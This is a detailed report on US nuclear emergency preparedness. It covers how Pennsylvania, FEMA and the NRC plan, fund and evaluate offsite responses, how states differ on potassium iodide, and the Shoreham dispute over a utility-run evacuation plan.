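Once the governor has decided, people with other regular jobs do most of the work. Briar Creek's plan divides it among police, fire, ambulance, transport, public works, radiation protection, communications and public information. One person may hold several of these posts if the township is short of staff. The police control traffic. The transport officer finds vehicles for nursing homes, day-care centres and residents without cars, and sets up pickup points. The ambulance service keeps a list of people with disabilities.

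The township government may have to evacuate too. It would move to a vocational school outside the zone. If possible, the operations centre would be the last organisation to leave the danger area.

Pennsylvania calls the counties inside a plant's zone "risk" counties and the ones that take in their evacuees "support" counties. The Susquehanna plant has two risk counties and seven support counties. Union County is one of the seven, and its Emergency Services' *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Plan* (2008) estimates that 2,189 evacuees would need a place to stay there. They would go first to an elementary school serving as a reception centre, which would direct them onwards.

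The operator is more involved in local planning than the formal division of roles suggests. Under Briar Creek's plan, the company sends new copies to the township after each annual review, and also supplies the county and PEMA. The plan's last page lists the document's location on PPL's computer system. A township with few paid staff probably could not keep such a plan current alone, but the plan is supposed to work independently of the company that produces the copies.

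| Body | Before an emergency | During an emergency | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Writes its recommendation procedure, estimates evacuation times, maintains the sirens, helps with local plans | Declares the emergency, notifies officials, recommends protective actions | The company |
| Counties and municipalities | Keep plans, staff and operations centres ready | Warn residents, direct traffic, provide transport and shelter | Local budgets, with some help from the operator |
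| State | PEMA maintains Annex E and reviews county plans; the radiation bureau trains its staff | The bureau assesses doses, the governor decides, PEMA coordinates | Fees on operators, through a state fund, as well as the state budget |
| FEMA | Reviews offsite plans and evaluates exercises | Coordinates federal help for the state | Fees on operators |
| NRC | Licenses and inspects the plant, and relies on FEMA's findings | Monitors the operator's response and advises officials | Mostly fees on operators |
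| EPA | Publishes the protective action guides | Helps to measure and assess radiation | Federal budget |

Operators thus pay a large share of the system's costs, including much of the cost of checking it. Because law and regulation set the fees, a company cannot withhold payment from an agency whose findings it dislikes. Local governments are in a weaker position because they depend on volunteers' time and on residents who accept a duty to prepare for an accident that has never happened there.

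### How FEMA approves a plan and keeps checking it

In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, President Carter made FEMA the lead agency for offsite nuclear planning. A regulation, 44 CFR Part 350, sets out how FEMA approves plans. The governor or a representative submits the state plan along with the local plans for a particular plant. FEMA's regional office reviews them with a committee from several federal agencies, holds a public meeting near the plant, and watches state and local officials carry out the plans in an exercise with the operator. FEMA headquarters then decides whether to approve them. It can withdraw approval if the plans stop being adequate.

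The review is based on NUREG-0654, which the NRC and FEMA both use to judge plans. In December 2019, the agencies published Revision 2, a complete revision that replaced the November 1980 text. According to the NRC, the 1980 text gave guidance on the 16 planning standards in 10 CFR 50.47.

FEMA and the NRC divide the work under a memorandum of understanding. They signed the first in January 1980 and replaced it that November, then again in 1985. Under a later revision, which CustomsMobile reprints, FEMA coordinates federal planning for the area outside the plant and takes the lead in assessing state and local plans. The NRC keeps responsibility for the plant and the licence. The current memorandum dates from July 2024.

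Between exercises, each state sends FEMA a yearly letter certifying that it has done the routine work, such as training and updating plans. FEMA's main direct check is the exercise it evaluates at each plant every two years. FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program Manual* (2015), which the agency has since replaced, sorted the criteria for these exercises into six areas:

- managing the emergency operation;
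- deciding on protective actions;
- carrying them out;
- measuring radiation in the field;
- alerting and informing the public;
- running support services, such as shelters and decontamination centres.

The exercises are large. In November 2019, evaluators watched three risk counties, two support counties and 21 municipalities, along with state agencies, schools, bus companies and amateur radio clubs, according to FEMA's *Limerick Generating Station After Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020). FEMA's regional committee chair decides on the findings, and headquarters approves them before the report goes to the NRC and the state.

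Evaluators see different parts of this response at different times. In the Limerick exercise, they visited nine shelters for evacuees in September and the reception centres in October. Schools gave their demonstrations on the morning of the main exercise, and state police showed how they would control traffic the day after it. This is sensible because a full rehearsal would mean closing real roads and taking thousands of children out of class, but it cannot show whether a county could do everything at once. The participants also knew the date. Staff from FEMA, PEMA, the radiation bureau and the plant's operator planned the exercise together and agreed beforehand what each participant would demonstrate.

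The Limerick scenario involved no release of radioactive material. Such a scenario can still be a difficult test, because a plant can reach a General Emergency before anything escapes, and officials who have practised only with large releases might wait for one before acting.

### What the evaluators find

FEMA grades the problems it finds. It changed the names of the two main grades between 2013 and 2016, so reports from either side of the change use different words for much the same thing:

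| Current name | Older name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 finding | Deficiency | Performance so poor that FEMA could conclude the public lacks adequate protection |
| Level 2 finding | Area requiring corrective action | A failure that would not by itself endanger the public |
| Planning issue | Planning issue | A fault in the written plan or procedure |

FEMA expects officials to correct a Level 1 finding within about four months, usually by repeating the part they got wrong while evaluators watch. They generally have until the next exercise to fix lesser problems, though many do so sooner.

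Pennsylvania's reports mostly record lesser problems. FEMA's *Three Mile Island Nuclear Generating Station After Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2013) lists no deficiencies, one area requiring corrective action and three planning issues from the April 2013 exercise. Participants resolved two of the planning issues within two days and successfully repeated the activity that needed correction about six weeks later. FEMA's *After Action Report/Improvement Plan for the Susquehanna Steam Electric Station* (2017) lists no Level 1 findings, one Level 2 finding and two planning issues from the October 2016 exercise.

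In an earlier exercise at the same plant, in October 2012, evaluators followed one of the state's field monitoring teams, which measure radiation outside the fence. The team's members did not know how to use potassium iodide, which emergency workers may need to take. They also could not show how they would use their detector to check themselves and their equipment for contamination. FEMA's *After Action Report/Improvement Plan Susquehanna Steam Electric Station* attributes both failures to a probable lack of training.

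The mistake with the detector matters because a team that misses contamination on its own equipment can carry it into the next air sample. Officials might then widen an evacuation based on a false reading. FEMA graded both problems as areas requiring corrective action.

Seven weeks later, evaluators questioned the team again. Its members now knew the adult dose of potassium iodide, its side effects and who should avoid it. One member checked another for contamination, and the team showed how to clean an air sampler part that was assumed to be contaminated. The state also added more detail on potassium iodide to the coordinator's briefing for field teams. The briefing change is probably the more lasting improvement, because it will reach people who were not there in 2012.

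In the same report, evaluators marked 12 criteria "not demonstrated" for the state's emergency operations centre, including deciding on protective actions, alerting the public and giving the public instructions. They also marked the radiation bureau's assessment centre "not demonstrated" on dose assessment. Other participants sounded sirens and practised their parts, but FEMA did not evaluate the state's handling of the protective action decision, on which the entire plan depends.

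FEMA's rules allow this because a state with several plants must take a full part in an exercise at only one of them every two years, in rotation, and may play a smaller role at the others. Bringing in the governor's staff for the same decision several times in two years would make little sense. Still, a favorable report on one plant may not cover the most important step, and a reader has to check the "not demonstrated" column to find out.

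### Faults on paper

Exercises can also miss problems that a careful reader would find. In April 2009, NRC staff reviewed the state and county plans submitted with the Bell Bend application. These plans already covered people living around the Susquehanna plant, where exercises had been held since it began operating in the 1980s. The reviewers' questions fill many pages of the NRC's *Bell Bend Nuclear Power Plant Draft Requests for Additional Information* (2009).

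The most worrying problems concern transport. Luzerne County's plan described agreements with 14 companies to provide vehicles. Eight of the companies had gone out of business, nobody could find copies of the agreements with another five, and there was no information about the last. Columbia County had agreements with two companies, but the agreements were more than ten years old and did not match the description in its plan.

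A coordinator using the plan during an evacuation would have called companies that no longer existed. Residents without cars might still have been evacuated. School districts and transit agencies also own buses, and the reviewers accepted, at least for medical transport, that a county could rely on the state's emergency law instead of signed agreements.

Other faults could have confused the order itself. Annex E called for officials to advise potassium iodide at a projected dose of 25 rem to an adult's thyroid, but the radiation bureau's procedure called for it at 5 rem to a child's thyroid, or as soon as the plant declared a General Emergency. In the same accident, an official following Annex E might have waited for a dose estimate while one following the bureau's procedure was ready to act immediately.

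The state plan aimed for sirens to cover 90 percent of people within five miles, although the federal objective was essentially everyone. It had draft texts for the opening broadcast but none for telling people about specific measures such as potassium iodide. Its definitions of the four emergency classes left out security threats. The two risk counties assumed in one paragraph that 30 percent of evacuees would need shelter and in another that 20 percent would.

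In these draft questions, the NRC asked for corrections or missing documents and did not declare the plans inadequate. Many of the faults were easy to fix. They had probably survived because different people maintained the state, county and bureau documents on different schedules, and because an exercise tests only the parts chosen for demonstration. For example, evaluators can watch a coordinator arrange buses without any bus leaving its depot. PPL never built Bell Bend, but its application gave outsiders a reason to read all of the plans together.

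### What the NRC can do to the licence

FEMA cannot fine a county or order it to buy new sirens. It reports its findings to the NRC, which applies the "reasonable assurance" test to operating plants as well as new ones. Under 10 CFR 50.54(s), the NRC can find that preparedness around an operating plant no longer meets that test. If the problems remain four months later, the commissioners must decide whether to shut the reactor down until they are fixed or take other enforcement action.

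Shutdown is not automatic. The operator can argue that the faults matter little at its plant, that it has arranged a temporary substitute, or that there are other compelling reasons to keep running. In 1983 the NRC gave the Indian Point plant, north of New York City, a deadline to fix failings in the surrounding counties' plans or close. When the deadline came, the NRC let the plant keep running.

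The threat is still useful because a company that could lose its operating licence has a financial reason to keep its neighbours prepared, by maintaining sirens, printing township plans and helping to train volunteers.

The two-year cycle was still running in 2026. In April, FEMA announced an exercise at Peach Bottom, near Pennsylvania's border with Maryland, to evaluate both states. FEMA said in the notice that it would send its evaluation to the NRC within 90 days for use in licensing decisions (Southern Maryland News Net, *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*, 2026).

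## Potassium iodide: a protective action that each state may decline

Pennsylvania's officials can tell people near a nuclear plant to take potassium iodide in an accident, and some residents already have tablets at home because the state gives them out every year. Kansas does not provide tablets to the public, and its policy is to evacuate people before any radioactive iodine reaches them. Both states comply with the same federal rule, which requires planners to consider the drug but lets them decide against it.

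### What the tablets do

Potassium iodide tablets protect the thyroid, a gland in the neck, from radioactive iodine. The thyroid absorbs ordinary and radioactive iodine alike. A tablet supplies enough ordinary iodine to fill the gland, which then takes up little of the radioactive iodine that the person later inhales or swallows. This reduces the risk of thyroid cancer and other thyroid disease. The tablets do not protect any other organ, and they have no effect on the other radioactive materials in a plume. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Potassium Iodide* therefore calls the drug a supplement to evacuation and sheltering.

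A tablet taken too late does little good because the thyroid has already absorbed the radioactive iodine. Experts disagree about the time limit. The NRC staff paper *Recommendation Regarding the Future of the Replenishment of Potassium Iodide* (King, 2026) gives a limit of three hours after exposure and cites the World Health Organization's limit of two hours. *Do I Need to Take Potassium Iodide*, a fact sheet from the federal research institute ORISE, gives a limit of 12 hours, measured from the release instead of from exposure.

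The limits apply most clearly to a single, short exposure. If a release goes on for days, a late tablet can still block iodine that a person has not yet inhaled. The NRC's 2025 literature review, *Evaluation of Implementation Strategies for Potassium Iodide*, describes a Japanese model of an accident whose main release came nine hours after the first. In the model, people who took the drug at nine hours received the lowest thyroid dose. Since nobody could predict that hour in a real accident, the modellers suggested basing the timing on the plant's preset triggers for declaring an emergency.

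The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its current thresholds in December 2001:

| Group | Projected thyroid dose at which FDA advises potassium iodide |
|---|---|
| Children and teenagers up to 18, and pregnant or breastfeeding women | 5 rem |
| Adults up to 40 | 10 rem |
| Adults over 40 | 500 rem |

The threshold is a hundred times higher for a 60-year-old than for a child because older adults have very little chance of developing thyroid cancer from the exposure and are more likely to suffer side effects from potassium iodide. EPA's single figure of 5 rem to a child's thyroid is easier to apply in an emergency, when officials may have only a rough dose estimate and have to write a single broadcast.

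### How "consider" entered the rules

In September 1995 Peter Crane, an NRC lawyer acting on his own behalf, petitioned the agency to make potassium iodide a required part of every plan, alongside evacuation and sheltering. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island had recommended stockpiling the drug, and Crane wanted the government to finally do it.

In June 1997 the NRC's commissioners backed a federal offer to buy tablets for any state that asked. That November Crane submitted a milder petition that would only require planners to consider the drug. In April 1999 the commissioners withdrew the money and proposed regional federal stockpiles instead. Crane responded by asking them to grant his original petition. FEMA also objected, arguing that regional stockpiles would complicate preparations. Other critics pointed out that officials would lose critical time moving the drug to where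 people needed it.

Crane's supporters argued that evacuation can fail when ice storms close roads or summer visitors clog the ones around the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. They also pointed to the children who developed thyroid cancer after Chernobyl, having received too little potassium iodide too late. Utilities and many state agencies replied that evacuation protects the whole body and that states had already considered the drug. Some state organisations feared that people with tablets would feel safe and not evacuate.

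In the NRC's *Consideration of Potassium Iodide in Emergency Plans* (2001), the commissioners required planners to consider the drug, dropped the regional stockpiles and restored the offer to pay for it. They declined to make the drug compulsory because they judged evacuation and sheltering adequate without it, and because its value depends on local conditions.

They also pointed out that the choice was between evacuating with potassium iodide and evacuating without it. This answers much of the opponents' case. Evacuation protects people better than the tablets do, but that is a reason to refuse the tablets only if handing them out would delay people or persuade them to stay.

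A state can meet the requirement with very little effort. The NRC expects officials to read the rule and a few federal guidelines and then "briefly deliberate" the state's position.

### Which states accepted

In December 2001, the head of the NRC's office for state programs wrote to the states, offering tablets on a first-come, first-served basis (Lohaus, 2001). The NRC reported that 19 states had asked for or received them by August 2004. According to the 2025 review, 24 states had a program.

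| Policy for the general public | States |
|---|---|
| Tablets available before an accident, with more held in reserve | Alabama, California, Connecticut, Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New York, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Tennessee |
| Tablets given out only after an accident | Arizona, Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, Mississippi, Virginia, West Virginia |
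| No program, despite an operating plant in the state | Georgia, Kansas, Missouri, Nebraska, Texas, Washington, Wisconsin |

The other 19 states have no program either, mostly because they have no plant nearby. The classification is approximate because the reviewers relied on public documents and made some mistakes. Their entry for New Hampshire describes Missouri, and they overlooked Wisconsin's Point Beach plant.

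States that declined said that the drug is complicated to distribute, protects against only one hazard and may give people a false sense of security. Some still keep it for people who cannot easily leave. In 2004 Texas had tablets for people with special needs but considered evacuation sufficient for everyone else, according to the National Research Council's *Distribution and Administration of Potassium Iodide* (2004). Georgia, Missouri and Nebraska provide the drug to emergency workers, who may have to stay after the public has left. Tennessee, by contrast, began giving tablets to households near the Sequoyah plant in advance, because drills had shown that handing them out after an accident could take too long.

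King notes that the National Research Council found in 2004 that some states' choices also appeared to depend on federal funding. That funding is now due to end. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' decision in June to stop buying tablets from fiscal year 2028, provided that a substitute arrangement is in place before November 2027. They would accept, for example, an agreement for the Department of Health and Human Services to supply the states, or an official extension of the tablets' shelf life.

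Ten states have tablets that expire in May 2028, and replacing them would cost about $2.14 million. Extending the expiry date is plausible because the drug itself is stable. Some old tablets dissolve a little slowly, but people can crush them and mix them with juice. The commissioners also told staff to prepare the case for a waiver that would end the federal duty to make tablets available within 10 miles of a plant. The White House science office granted a similar waiver in 2008 for the area between 10 and 20 miles because it had concluded that evacuation and controls on contaminated food worked better there.

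### Tablets at home or at the reception centre

The operator of Ontario's Darlington plant, east of Toronto, delivers tablets to households within 10 kilometres, where about 131,000 people live. Residents do not have to apply for them. In 2020, Burtt and colleagues modelled severe accidents at the plant. According to the NRC staff's summary, evacuation, sheltering and the tablets together eliminated the added risk of thyroid cancer within 10 kilometres. At 12 kilometres, just outside the delivery area, the risk to children rose by as much as 600 percent over the baseline.

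The result for the inner area follows almost directly from the model's assumptions that everyone who evacuated received no dose, and that everyone with tablets took them within an hour of exposure and was completely protected. In practice, a household has to find the tablets and know when to take them. In another study, Canadians surveyed near Michigan's Fermi plant, which is across the border from Ontario, understood little about using the drug, and none knew where their reception centre was.

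Programs that require residents to do something usually reach fewer homes. In 2009 Michigan began mailing vouchers that people could exchange for free tablets at a pharmacy, but only 5.3 percent of eligible homes used the vouchers. Almost half of the voucher users who answered a later survey did not know when to take the drug or which part of the body it protects. Slovenia reached 20 percent of residents near its Krško plant in 2013 by letting them collect tablets from pharmacies. It later required a doctor's prescription, and only 26 people collected tablets between 2017 and August 2020.

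New Jersey's results were much more uneven. The state offered tablets at six clinics in 2002, and coverage ranged from 1 percent of homes in some areas to 60 percent in others. About two and a half years later, 95 percent of the recipients surveyed said they knew where their tablets were. That is some evidence against the common objection that people lose their tablets, although nobody verified the answers.

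Stockpiling tablets centrally avoids these problems, but people get them later. All seven states that rely on stockpiles alone plan to give the drug to evacuees at reception centres. Florida puts its centres outside the evacuated area so that nobody delays leaving to collect a tablet. Handing out tablets at these centres can work in a slow accident, when people arrive before the release or soon after it.

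Handing out tablets at a reception centre works badly in a fast release. At Alder Point, the invented plant from earlier sections, a fast release could begin at about 11:00, and people between two and five miles downwind stay indoors until at least 14:15. They would not get tablets from the centre until more than three hours after the plume could first have reached them, whereas tablets kept at home would have been within reach all morning.

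In a modelling study for the NRC, *Quantitative Evaluation of Potassium Iodide Implementation Strategies for Emergency Preparedness and Response*, Garcia and Clavier (2026) compared ways of distributing the tablets. According to King, they found that the method could change projected thyroid doses by a factor of ten or more. In a fast release, going out to fetch tablets could do more harm than going without them, while tablets already at home were potentially the most effective supplementary measure. Evacuation remained the best protection under every method. The modelling was based on ideal conditions, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

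### Fukushima, March 2011: tablets without an instruction

When the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan released radioactive iodine in March 2011, local authorities had potassium iodide tablets in stock, but most residents never heard an instruction to take them. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament to investigate the accident reported in 2012 that the national emergency headquarters and the prefectural government had both failed to give proper instructions, even though the drug's benefits and timing were well understood. NRC staff also blame broken communications and confusion over the practical details.

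Officials in Miharu, a town roughly 50 kilometres west of the plant, acted on their own on 15 March, handing out tablets and telling residents to take them. Nishikawa and colleagues later studied the town's children and found that 94.9 percent had received tablets but only 63.5 percent had taken them. Intake was lowest among children under three, who are among those who benefit most from the drug. Parents who withheld it did so mainly because they worried about its safety, and some said the instructions were unclear. Nobody in the town reported side effects.

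King writes that Japan had no plans for administering potassium iodide and that the evidence that authorities used it is anecdotal. The Miharu figures are stronger evidence, and they show that a town could get tablets to nearly every child in an emergency but that many parents would still hesitate to use them.

They do not show that the tablets prevented any cancers. Thyroid checks of children in the prefecture soon after the accident found no dose as high as 50 millisieverts (5 rem), the level at which FDA would advise a child to take potassium iodide. Prompt evacuation and food controls helped keep doses down. But officials could not have known in mid-March that doses would stay so low.

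Japan then began distributing tablets in advance to people within 5 kilometres of its plants, starting in Kagoshima Prefecture in 2014. Organisers there screened 4,715 residents for possible side effects and referred 132 to a doctor. The screening gave worried parents a chance to ask questions long before an accident. Even so, in a later survey near the Genkai plant, 40 percent of the guardians who had not collected tablets for their children said worry about side effects was the reason.

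### One declaration, different instructions

The Vogtle plant is on the Georgia side of the Savannah River, and its ten-mile zone extends into South Carolina. If the operator declared a General Emergency, both states would learn of it at about the same time. South Carolina could tell people to take the potassium iodide tablets it had given them to keep at home, while Georgia could tell its residents to leave or stay indoors but has no tablets set aside for them. Families on opposite banks could therefore receive different instructions for the same projected thyroid dose, even with both states following their plans.

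Three states share the zone around Pennsylvania's Beaver Valley plant. Pennsylvania and Ohio give out potassium iodide tablets before any accident, while West Virginia releases them only after one and only if its health officials approve.

States that have potassium iodide tablets may also differ in when they tell people to take them. Virginia's health department recommends the drug when the projected thyroid dose exceeds 5 rem, so someone has to estimate the dose first. Under the Pennsylvania radiation bureau's 2009 procedure, the declaration of a General Emergency could be enough on its own.

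Broadcasts reach both sides of a border, so people will hear advice they cannot follow. Some may go looking for tablets when they should be leaving or staying indoors. In New Jersey, 63 percent of survey respondents said they would probably go to a hospital emergency department if they thought a plant had exposed them to radiation.

European regulators have tried to reduce such conflicts by proposing that neighbouring countries base their decisions on the dose assessment of the country where the accident happens. National guidelines still differ, including on how long one dose of potassium iodide works. The NRC left the choice to each state because local conditions vary. This is a good reason for Kansas and Pennsylvania to have different policies, but a weaker one for two communities a few miles apart under the same plume.

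## Shoreham: what happened when the county and state refused to plan

Kansas and Georgia declined one protective action for the public, but in early 1983 Suffolk County, which covers the eastern part of Long Island in New York, refused to adopt any emergency plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant. Its legislators decided that no plan could protect residents from a serious accident at the plant, which the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) had nearly finished building. The state took the same position. LILCO could still have declared a General Emergency and recommended an evacuation, but the officials who received the recommendation would have had no plan for acting on it.

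Since 1980 a new plant had needed adequate offsite planning to get an operating licence, so the refusal threatened to keep Shoreham shut. Over the next six years LILCO and the federal government tried to provide that planning themselves. The plant got its licence but never opened.

### How the county changed its mind

The county at first supported the plant. Its executive, H. Lee Dennison, spoke in support of the construction permit in 1970, and his successors worked with LILCO on an emergency plan that the county approved in 1978. After Three Mile Island, the county needed a better plan. In 1981 it agreed to write one, with LILCO paying the projected cost of $245,000, according to the court opinion in *Cuomo v. Long Island Lighting Company* (1985).

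In February 1982 the county told LILCO that it would return the $150,000 it had received, because taking the money looked like a conflict of interest. County planners finished a new plan that December anyway. County legislators held hearings on it in January 1983 and then rejected it. Under their Resolution 111-1983, no local plan for an accident at Shoreham "shall be adopted or implemented".

All the land in Shoreham's ten-mile zone was in Suffolk County, according to a 1985 NRC appeal document, so a single legislature could withdraw all local participation in the emergency response. The state could have tried to plan without the county. Governor Mario Cuomo appointed an independent panel, the Marburger Commission, to study the problem. After reviewing its work, he announced that the state would not adopt or carry out a plan either.

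### Roads, and people who would leave unasked

Shoreham is on Long Island's north shore. The main roads run east and west, and the only way to drive off the island is through New York City. People living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it and past it to get away. The county argued that the roads could not carry everyone out in time.

Much of this argument depended on shadow evacuation from outside the ten-mile zone. At Three Mile Island, the governor advised about 3,500 pregnant women and young children to leave, but roughly 144,000 people left. In a 1982 survey for Suffolk County, about half of Long Island's households said they would leave if officials evacuated the ten-mile zone. About a quarter said they would leave even if officials only asked people within five miles to stay indoors. Cars from farther west would then have filled the roads ahead of people leaving the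 zone.

LILCO's experts replied, rightly, that people do not necessarily do what they tell a survey. They also argued that clear instructions would keep most people at home. The Three Mile Island figures are harder to dismiss because they describe what people did, although officials there had given confused advice, which planning should prevent. But clear instructions work only if people trust whoever gives them, and around Shoreham they would have come from LILCO, the company many residents were trying to stop.

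Even if the county was right about traffic, a plan that got half the people out in time would be better than no plan. The NRC looks for dose reductions that are reasonable and feasible in the circumstances. It has never required a plan to clear the zone within a fixed time or keep doses below a fixed level. The county's refusal made sense as a way to keep the plant closed, but if the NRC licensed Shoreham anyway, residents would be living near the plant in a county that had not prepared for an accident.

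### A county's work done by 1,300 company staff

LILCO responded by writing its own four-volume plan, which assigned the governments' duties to an organisation of more than 1,300 LILCO employees and consultants. A LILCO employee would direct the organisation and be responsible for assessing the accident, choosing the protective actions, declaring an emergency and telling the public what to do, using 89 sirens, special radios and the Emergency Broadcast System.

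LILCO would also have run the evacuation. It planned to station 193 traffic guides at 147 points, make a two-mile stretch of road one-way and block the roads near the plant. Its staff would park company vehicles in traffic lanes just before certain entrance ramps, forcing drivers into the next lane so that cars on the ramps could join without stopping. Tow trucks would remove stalled cars. Afterwards, the company would decide when people could go home.

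Under this plan, the same company would have issued both the recommendation and the order. Normally, a governor who suspects that the operator is playing down an accident can order more protection than the operator recommends. LILCO's director would have had to judge whether their own employer, which had a large financial interest in the decision, was playing down an accident.

### Whether a company may order an evacuation

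The state, the county and the town of Southampton sued, arguing that LILCO had no legal power to carry out the plan. In February 1985, Justice Geiler of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, ruled against the company.

LILCO argued that it could do anything New York law did not forbid. It said it would not be using the state's police power (the government's authority to protect public health and safety), because its guides would neither force anyone to obey nor arrest those who refused. It also relied on a law giving corporations the powers "necessary or convenient" to their business. LILCO reasoned that these included the power to carry out an emergency plan, because it needed a plan to get a licence and a licence to sell electricity from Shoreham.

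Geiler rejected all of this. He wrote that only the state, and local governments to which it has delegated the police power, can exercise that power. A corporation has only the powers that the state gives it, and nothing in New York law gave an electric company the power to manage the evacuation of 160 square miles. He found LILCO's precedents unhelpful, including one in which a court had allowed a corporation running a home for people aged 60 and over to admit someone who was 59.

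His answer on coercion is the most useful part of the opinion. He reasoned that drivers have to go where the company wants when it makes a road one-way or parks a truck across a lane of the Long Island Expressway. In his view, an evacuation announcement on the emergency broadcast channel is also coercive, even if nobody will be arrested for ignoring it. By that reasoning, a company is not free to issue an instruction to the public just because it calls the instruction "advice".

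LILCO argued before the NRC's licensing board that federal nuclear law overrode any state law that blocked its plan. Suffolk County and the State of New York disputed this. In 1988 New York's highest court threw out the suits as a request for an advisory opinion, without deciding whether LILCO had the powers it claimed. Geiler's reasoning carefully explains why a private company cannot simply take over the government's role in an emergency, but it is therefore not binding precedent.

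Geiler also said that if LILCO believed the state and county were neglecting their duty to protect people, it could either ask a court to order them to act or make its case to the voters.

### The exercise of February 1986

LILCO still had to test its plan in an exercise before the NRC would issue a licence, according to *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, a January 1986 White House memo by John Roberts, now Chief Justice. The county and state would not take part, so the NRC and FEMA proposed that federal employees play the county and state officials.

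The Suffolk County Legislature (1985) had already tried to stop this with a local law to protect the county's police powers. The law made it a crime to play the part of a county or state official in such a test. The federal agencies assured the county that nobody would exercise real police powers, and a federal court blocked the law days before the exercise.

The exercise, held on 13 February 1986, tested whether LILCO's staff knew their jobs. They had some trouble, such as responding slowly to simulated road accidents. A licensing board later concluded that the exercise had revealed fundamental flaws in the plan. But the exercise could not show what Suffolk County's police or New York's governor would do, because federal employees following a script stood in for them.

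Frank Petrone, the director of FEMA's New York regional office, wrote in his draft of the agency's report that the plan could not work without the state and local governments, and that FEMA therefore could not give reasonable assurance that the public would be protected. He resigned in April 1986 when his superiors in Washington told him to remove that statement. FEMA published the report without an overall finding for or against the plan. Later in April, the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and opposition to Shoreham grew.

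Petrone's resignation is evidence of how much pressure the evaluators were under. FEMA's senior officials were unwilling to publish an unfavourable opinion on a plant that was otherwise ready to run.

### What the NRC decided to assume

In July 1986 the NRC's commissioners ruled in the Shoreham case that a company's plan might be good enough without the government's cooperation. Officials had said they would never work with LILCO, even during an accident, but the commissioners refused to accept this. They reasoned that officials would have to help and would turn to LILCO's plan because it was "clearly superior to no plan at all".

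The NRC wrote this idea, which it calls the realism doctrine, into its regulations in October 1987. The proposal had drawn about 11,500 letters and 27,000 signed form letters. In August the House of Representatives had voted 261 to 160 against barring the rule's use at Shoreham and Seabrook, the only two plants it then affected. Seabrook is in New Hampshire, but its emergency planning zone extends into Massachusetts, which had also refused to plan.

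The commissioners justified the rule in *Evaluation of the Adequacy of Off-Site Emergency Planning* (1987), relying mainly on a 1980 law that required the NRC to look first for an acceptable state or local plan. If there was none, the agency could license a plant based on a "State, local, or utility plan" that gave reasonable assurance of safety. Congress had not wanted to penalise a company because state or local governments failed to act. The law had since expired, but the NRC considered its general powers sufficient for the rule.

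To get a licence under the rule, a company must show three things:

- It falls short of the planning standards wholly or substantially because a state or local government will not take part.
- It has made a sustained, good-faith effort to get that government to take part, and has given it copies of the plan.
- Its own plan gives reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken.

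For the last of these, the NRC uses the standards it applies to government plans but makes allowances for what a company cannot do alone. It also assumes that officials will do their best to protect the public in a real emergency, and that they will generally follow the company's plan. Opponents can rebut the second assumption, for instance by producing an adequate plan of their own that they would really use.

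The NRC acknowledged that a company's plan was unlikely to protect people as well as one with full government support. In 1986 the commissioners suggested they might look for dose reductions "generally comparable" to those that government cooperation would achieve. In the final rule they dropped this comparison and required only that each plan be adequate.

### The case for and against the assumption

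The first assumption is very hard to dispute. The NRC pointed to two centuries in which American officials had done their utmost in emergencies. A county executive who opposes a plant will still send the police if its core melts, and would probably rather use a flawed plan than improvise one. Without the assumption, officials could defeat any company's plan by promising to do nothing in an emergency, even though they would, and should, break that promise.

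New York, Massachusetts and others challenged the rule in court and lost. In *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States* (1988), the First Circuit noted that none of the challengers seriously disputed that officials would try to protect people. The court also found it reasonable to expect officials to follow the only plan available, whatever they had said about it before. But it decided only whether the rule was reasonable in general, and left opponents free to challenge its use at a particular plant.

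The best argument against the rule is that officials would try to respond but might not be able to. The NRC has to find that adequate measures "can and will" be taken. Good intentions support only the "will", because whether officials can act depends on the preparation they have refused to do. Evaluators found mistakes even in Pennsylvania, where officials took part in planning and exercises. A police force that had never practised with LILCO's traffic guides would probably have made worse ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the First Circuit that the NRC was also assuming, without saying so, that local governments had the resources to follow the company's plan. The judges did not think the rule assumed this.

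How much this matters depends on how fast the accident unfolds. In the slow accident at the invented Alder Point plant, officials had three and a half hours between the first notice and the second evacuation recommendation. Unprepared officials could do a lot in that time with the help of a company's plan and staff. In the fast release, an official who had never read the plan would have little choice but to approve whatever the company proposed.

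The second assumption is weaker, even in a slow accident. Suffolk's leaders had studied evacuation and concluded that it would fail. They might reasonably have told people to stay indoors while LILCO's guides were preparing to evacuate them. The county also could not use the most obvious rebuttal to the assumption, because it required a workable plan and the county maintained that none existed.

FEMA had told the NRC that it was reluctant to judge a plan without government participation because it would have to guess too much. The NRC replied that FEMA could identify the guesses, and that too much uncertainty would make a favourable finding difficult, but it never specified how much.

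### FEMA as the last resort

President Reagan went further than the NRC, which had assumed that local officials would respond. His Executive Order 12657, issued on 18 November 1988, told FEMA to prepare in case they did not (White House, 1988). FEMA had to use the company's resources as far as possible, consult the governor and local officials, and substitute federal resources only as a last resort. But it had to be ready to carry out any function needed to protect the public, including warning people, helping them evacuate and sheltering them.

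*Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out FEMA's procedure. The company's chief executive writes to FEMA, certifying that a state or local government has declined to plan or failed to plan adequately, and documenting the company's attempts to change that government's mind. FEMA tells the governor and local leaders within 5 days, and they have 10 days to reply. FEMA decides whether the company is right within 45 days of the letter, but can take up to 30 days more. If FEMA agrees with the company, federal agencies can help write the company's plan, commit staff and buildings to it, and take part in its exercises.

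In a real emergency, FEMA can take "command and control" if no competent state or local authority is available, and must hand it back as soon as feasible. Command and control includes deciding on protective actions and issuing those decisions. This is the only arrangement in which a federal official could issue the order that a state or county would otherwise issue.

Its legal basis was uncertain, because a president can direct federal agencies but may not be able to give them a state's police power. Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who had joined the lawsuit against the NRC's rule, asked the Congressional Research Service about this in early 1989.

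The order also gives FEMA conflicting jobs, since it must help prepare a company's plan and then evaluate it as if a state had written it. FEMA is to recover its costs, as far as the law permits, from the company and from the governments that refused to plan, so a county could be billed for the federal planning done in its place.
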